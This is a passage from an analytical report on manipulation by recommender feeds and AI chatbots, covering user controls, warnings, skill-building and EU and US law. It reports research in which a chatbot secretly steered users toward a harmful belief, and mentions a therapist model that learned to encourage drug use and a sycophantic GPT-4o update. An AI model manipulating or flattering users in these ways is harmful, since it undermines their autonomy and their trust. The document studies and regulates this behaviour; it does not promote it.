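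They then gave 19 members of the film site Letterboxd eight minutes with the filters alone and eight with both filters and requests. On a seven-point scale, adding requests raised the sense of control from 4.4 to 5.4 and satisfaction from 4.9 to 5.7. People marked 16% of the films as interesting with requests and 14% without, but a study of 19 film enthusiasts can't show that a platform would lose no engagement. The platform would normally choose how much weight to give requests. The study gave them nearly all the weight, but with a weight near zero, a request would change almost nothing.

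On most platforms, at most a few percent of users use ranking controls, not counting the choice of whom to follow. This estimate comes from *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), which draws on information from the platforms.

Newer evidence is more encouraging but comes from people who were probably more interested than average. In a 53-day trial described in *Beyond Centralization* (2026), participants changed their settings 248 times and asked at least 79 times not to see something again. They preferred a personalized feed by default and liked having diversity as an option. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) reports that people can now choose from tens of thousands of custom feeds, some of which have tens of thousands of users. Adopting a feed someone else built takes much less effort than tuning one's own.

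Low use of controls doesn't prove that people are content. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) points out that most controls assume users know what to adjust, when they may only feel that something is off. People may also give up if they can't tell whether a control did anything. *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2025) concludes that people feel a sense of agency only if they can see evidence that their actions matter. In *PILOT*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) had ten people compare three sets of controls for a feed on the social network Bluesky. More controls didn't necessarily feel like more work, and it mattered more whether people could check and repair the results.

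*Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes that users write instructions such as "show me more posts about PEPFAR", the American HIV programme. The platform would keep these instructions in a log, where users could edit them or turn each one up or down. The log would also give users a baseline, in their own words, of what they wanted before months of using the feed could influence them.

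Platforms have a financial reason not to promote some of these controls. *Bonsai* (2025) cites a long-running Twitter experiment in which users with a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day. It also cites 2020 Meta tests in which partly chronological feeds cut the time people spent on Facebook by 20% and on Instagram by 10%. As long as most people leave their settings alone, the default ranking affects far more users than the controls do.

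### Telling people about the influence

A warning reaches people who never open a settings page. The simplest kind tells people they are being nudged, and for defaults this seems to change little. The study of medical-care forms that Schmidt cites, published in 2015 by the economist George Loewenstein and colleagues, used hypothetical forms. Some people learned about the default before filling in the form, and others learned afterwards and could revise their answers. The default still influenced both groups. In 2018, Hendrik Bruns and colleagues similarly found that explaining a default donation to climate protection didn't weaken its effect.

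Defenders of nudging can fairly say that these defaults don't depend on secrecy. But the results don't show that disclosure gave people more control. People may have accepted the default because they saw nothing wrong with it, or because changing it was still inconvenient.

A warning can have a much larger effect when it exposes a hostile aim. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot that was secretly steering them toward a harmful belief, as in Shen and colleagues' experiment. About half also used DISARM, an interface that, after the third reply, warned them that the chatbot could be manipulative and tagged each suspect message as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. They could open a message to see the suspect phrase, the tactic and the hidden aim behind it.

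On a 100-point scale, people without the interface moved 15.3 points toward the harmful belief, and people with it moved 3.3 points. Adjusted for topic, the difference was 12.1 points (7.9 to 16.3). Warned participants also trusted the chatbot's intentions less, rating them 3.5 out of 7 instead of 5.0. Their willingness to act on its advice fell less than their trust, and they confronted it about its motives in fewer than one in twenty of their messages.

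The comparison does not show why the interface worked. Every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, and none got a warning without the explanations. People who learn that a chatbot is manipulating them may discount everything it says, including what is true. To find out whether DISARM helps people tell good advice from bad, researchers would have to test it with an honest assistant as well.

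An honest assistant would also help people interpret the numbers. The researchers offered participants topics they had first rated low, and unusually low ratings tend to rise a little when people answer again. If this effect accounts for 3 points of the rise in each group, the chatbot moved unwarned people by about 12 points and warned people by almost nothing.

DISARM also didn't have to detect tactics, because the chatbot planned its tactic before each reply and the interface displayed the plan. A real manipulator wouldn't supply its plan. When Smith and colleagues had a language model identify the tactics from the text alone, its labels agreed with the researchers' little better than chance, and two of the researchers agreed only moderately with each other.

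Even a good detector would raise many false alarms if manipulation is rare. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for false beliefs in about 760 of every million Claude conversations. If manipulation were equally rare, a detector that caught 90% of cases and wrongly flagged 1% of other conversations would raise 684 correct alarms and 9,992 false ones per million conversations. About 94% of its warnings would be wrong, and people would soon learn to ignore them.

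### Training skills

Many people would overestimate that detector, because "catches 90%" and "wrongly flags 1%" both sound impressive. Counting conversations makes the problem obvious. The psychologists Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer found in 2001 that people who learned to turn percentages into counts remembered the method better than those who learned the standard formula.

Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff call teaching such a method a *boost*. In a 2017 paper, they contrasted boosts, which build people's skills, with nudges. The difference shows when the intervention ends. If an employer drops automatic enrolment, new staff enrol at the old rate again, but employees who have learned to read a pension statement keep that skill.

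A boost teaches a skill, which requires the person's cooperation, and she can use that skill for purposes its teacher never had in mind, or against the teacher. A good literature course gives its students the same freedom, unlike a school for fanatics. The planner also needs to know less about each person's goals. For example, an employer can help an employee work out whether she would be better off in the pension plan instead of guessing for her.

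But learning takes time and interest, and the people who most need a skill may be the least likely to sign up. People also can't see some kinds of influence. A person can learn to recognize a guilt trip in a message, but can't tell from any single post in a slanted feed which posts the algorithm left out. Relying on boosts puts the burden on users, when the company could change the feed.

DISARM might work partly as a boost if its explanations teach people to recognize the tactics. A second conversation some weeks later, without the tags, would show whether they had learned anything.

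### Rules written for models

AI developers can also tell the model how it may influence people. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 allows it to change minds by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion. It forbids exploiting psychological weaknesses or biases, and adds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models' behavior, tells the assistant not to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, including through psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or stressing one side.

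Anthropic's check resembles the account of manipulation as hidden influence. By itself, it would miss an open guilt trip like Mike's, because his daughter knew exactly how he felt. The ban on exploiting weaknesses is meant to cover such cases. The rule about legitimate means is closer to Klenk's view, because legitimacy depends on whether the method gives the person reasons.

Written rules don't guarantee the behaviour they describe. OpenAI's Model Spec included a rule against sycophancy in February 2025, two months before the company released the GPT-4o update that flattered users. Publishing the rule at least gave outsiders a standard to hold the company to.

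A model that checks its replies one at a time misses gradual changes in a user's opinions, as does a penalty on distance from her current opinion. Each answer can be honest and well argued, while a year of slightly agreeable answers moves her far from her original views. To notice this, a developer would have to compare what she says now with what she said a year ago, which means keeping a long record of her beliefs that she might not want the company to have.

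## Where the law draws the line

Lawmakers have to define manipulation in a way that lets a regulator prove it. The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation by AI systems, and its Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates how online platforms design their services and rank content. The United States has no general ban on manipulation and relies on consumer protection law and on state laws that mostly protect children.

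### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since February 2025. It prohibits supplying or using an AI system if all of these are true:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
3. It does this by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take one they would not otherwise have taken.
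4. This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The Act's first draft mentioned only subliminal techniques. Amendments from the European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The Act doesn't define any of the three, so the main source on their meaning is the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. The guidelines came out the same month the ban took effect and don't bind the courts.

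The guidelines describe manipulative techniques as those that are designed, or objectively aim, to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, typically by exploiting biases or vulnerabilities. The ban also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist, so the law is closer to Klenk than to Susser and colleagues on whether manipulation has to be hidden.

The European Commission says the ban can apply even if no human intended the manipulation, although the word "purposefully" suggests that somebody must. A system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because the people who rate it approve of them. The Commission's reading would cover a real version of the simulated therapist that learned to encourage drug use. If the manipulation is "merely incidental", however, the provider is safe as long as it took appropriate measures against any significant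 harm that was reasonably likely. The test resembles negligence, because it depends on what the company could have foreseen and what it did about it. A court could still decide that "purposefully" requires more.

The ban doesn't cover lawful persuasion. In the guidelines, persuasion is open about its aims, gives people relevant and accurate information, and leaves them able to judge it for themselves. It may appeal to emotion as well as reason. The guidelines contrast a system whose personalized recommendations rely on transparent algorithms and on users' own preferences and controls with one that steers people using images shown too briefly to notice. Most real feeds lie somewhere between the two, and the guidelines don't specify how much transparency is enough. Consent can also matter, so a language course could use subliminal techniques if it told its users about them and they freely agreed.

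The requirement of significant harm narrows the ban most. The guidelines describe a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking, and treat it as lawful because any discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. Many philosophers would still call this manipulation. Even the chatbot that secretly sells paid mental health apps, the clearest of the five test cases, might fall outside the ban if its users lose only the price of a subscription. EU consumer law would be a better basis for a complaint because it doesn't require significant harm.

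Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission argues that regulators should interpret the prohibitions narrowly because the penalties are severe.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act, postponing many of its rules for high-risk systems. The amendments rolled back nothing already in force, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, so the manipulation ban still applies. They added prohibitions on sexual images of people who haven't consented and on child sexual abuse material, which took effect on 2 December. They also put AI systems built into very large online platforms under the supervision of the Commission's AI Office, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75*, so any case against a major feed would probably start with that office.

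As of early December 2026, there appears to have been no public enforcement of the manipulation ban. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, but about safety incidents rather than manipulation.

### What platforms owe their users

Article 25 of the DSA bans online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. Unlike the AI Act, it doesn't require significant harm. But it doesn't apply to practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains.

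The Commission's first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, was partly for breaking this article. X sold the blue checkmark, which Twitter had once used to mark accounts it had verified, and the Commission found that this misled users about who was behind an account. It is much easier to prove that a badge is misleading than that a feed is, because anyone can look at the badge and check what it takes to get one.

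Article 27 also requires platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language, along with any options for changing them. Article 38 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom took Meta to court in Amsterdam, and in October 2025 the court ordered the company to stop switching Dutch users back to the profiled feed after they had chosen another one.

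Both rights offer limited protection against gradual influence. A platform can comply with Article 27 without revealing, or even knowing, how its ranking changes users' opinions. The experiment on X also suggests that switching feeds may not undo a shift that has already happened.

Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act require very large platforms to assess the systemic risks that their design and algorithms create, and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them. The risks include negative effects on elections, civic discourse, children and mental well-being. A regulator can therefore act on a danger to a population without identifying a particular victim.

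### Addictive design

In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found under the DSA that TikTok's infinite scroll and similar features could put users into "autopilot mode". *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and could be fined up to 6% of its parent company's global turnover. In July the Commission made similar preliminary findings about infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations on Facebook and Instagram (MediaPost, *EU Commission*, 2026).

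Preliminary findings are accusations that a company can answer before the Commission decides. They mainly concern how long and how compulsively people use an app. A platform could remove infinite scroll and autoplay and still rank the same posts in the same order.

The Commission addressed the ranking more directly in November, when it told TikTok to change its "For You" feed because of a "rabbit hole effect". According to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026), the concern is that the algorithm may expose children and vulnerable people to harmful content. TikTok rejected this as "fundamentally inaccurate". The case should be easier to make than one about political opinion, because investigators can record what the feed shows to test accounts, and few people dispute that some of this material is bad for children.

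On 11 November the Commission also proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices. Its Article 10 would ban interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. As EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out, the ban would apply to every trader with an online interface, not only platforms, and would close the gap that Article 25 leaves. The Commission could add designs to a blacklist without a new law.

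The proposal also covers addictive design. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome many of the proposal's ideas but question its scope and coherence. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on the proposal, which would apply a year after entering into force.

Even if it passes, it will fit some kinds of steering better than others. The Commission's 2021 guidance on the existing directive counts continuing to scroll through a feed as a consumer's decision, so a design that traps people in an app could be covered. A change in someone's view of immigration is much harder to describe as economic behaviour.

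### The United States

The closest federal counterpart is the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive commercial practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

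The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used these powers, together with a law on online subscriptions, against interfaces that trap customers. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had signed people up for Prime without their consent and made cancelling difficult. Customers' subscription payments showed who had lost money and how much, but a slanted feed leaves no such evidence.

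California's privacy law comes closer to the philosophical definitions. It defines a dark pattern as an interface with the substantial effect of "subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". But the law uses this definition mainly to decide when consent to the use of personal data is valid, so it doesn't ban manipulative feeds in general.

Some state laws restrict personalization itself, so regulators don't have to prove manipulation. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, passed in 2024, bars platforms from using data about users under 18 to rank their feeds unless a parent agrees. The state's attorney general released draft rules in September 2025, and the law takes effect 180 days after the rules are completed. California passed a similar law, and a federal appeals court refused to block most of it in September 2025. To enforce such a law, a regulator has to show what data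 the feed used and how old the user was, but not how the feed affected the user.

Laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, mostly require disclosure and safety measures. New York's has been in force since November 2025 and California's since January 2026. Both require operators to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts and, in some circumstances, to remind users that they are not talking to a person. An earlier version of the California bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people engaged, but legislators removed that provision. A chatbot that slowly made its users more dependent could therefore comply with the remaining rules.

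The First Amendment limits how far such laws can go. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to display as expression. It left open whether the same protection extends to feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online". Engagement-driven feeds may work this way, so their legal protection is uncertain.

### A feed that shifts opinions slowly

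Suppose an engagement-driven feed moves its adult users' average opinion on immigration by 0.1 standard deviations over six months. Every post is lawful and accurate, nobody at the company wanted the shift, and no single post is harmful.

| Rule | What a regulator would have to show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | A forbidden technique, a distorted decision and significant harm | All three, especially harm |
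| DSA, Article 25 | A design that manipulates users or impairs free and informed decisions | Whether ordinary ranking does this |
| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | A systemic risk that the company failed to assess or reduce | Whether the shift is a negative effect |
| FTC Act, unfairness | Substantial injury that users can't reasonably avoid | What the injury is |
| State laws on feeds | A personalized feed shown to a minor without a parent's consent | They don't cover adults |

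Regulators don't always have to prove intent, at least in Europe, where showing an effect can be enough. Causation is harder to prove, because click records can't establish it and a regulator would need a randomized experiment. The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to platform data, but that access doesn't require a platform to assign its users to different feeds and survey them.

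Even a perfect experiment would leave the AI Act's other elements in doubt. An average shift of 0.1 standard deviations could mean that everyone moved by 0.1, or that one person in ten moved by a full standard deviation and the rest not at all. In the first case, each change is probably the kind of minor influence that the guidelines exclude. In the second, some people changed a great deal, but the average member of the group didn't. Under the guidelines, regulators start with that average member. They may also consider specific individuals, but a comparison of group averages can't identify the people who changed.

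The Act also requires that the technique lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have made. The guidelines list the formation of opinions and beliefs among the things a technique can impair, but a changed opinion does not meet this requirement unless it leads to a decision. A vote is a decision, but because the ballot is secret, it is hard to prove that a technique changed how someone voted.

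Harm is the hardest element. The European Commission accepts that psychological harm can build up over time and that cumulative effects and the number of people affected both matter. But it also requires the effects on individuals to be "material and significant in each case", so a very small harm to each of ten million people would not qualify. American law is broader on this point. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, a small harm to many people can be substantial, though emotional and other subjective harms ordinarily don't count.

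It is also not obvious that the users were harmed. Someone who now wants more or fewer work visas has not been injured by holding that opinion, and a regulator who claimed otherwise would be taking a political side. A case would be easier if the feed had made people hate their opponents or lose sleep.

The systemic-risk duties fit this feed best because they apply to populations and don't depend on a victim, a decision or an intention. Under these duties, the Commission could ask the company whether it has tested how its ranking changes users' opinions over several months and, if it hasn't, how it concluded that the risk was small. Officials wouldn't have to choose which opinions people should hold to ask this.
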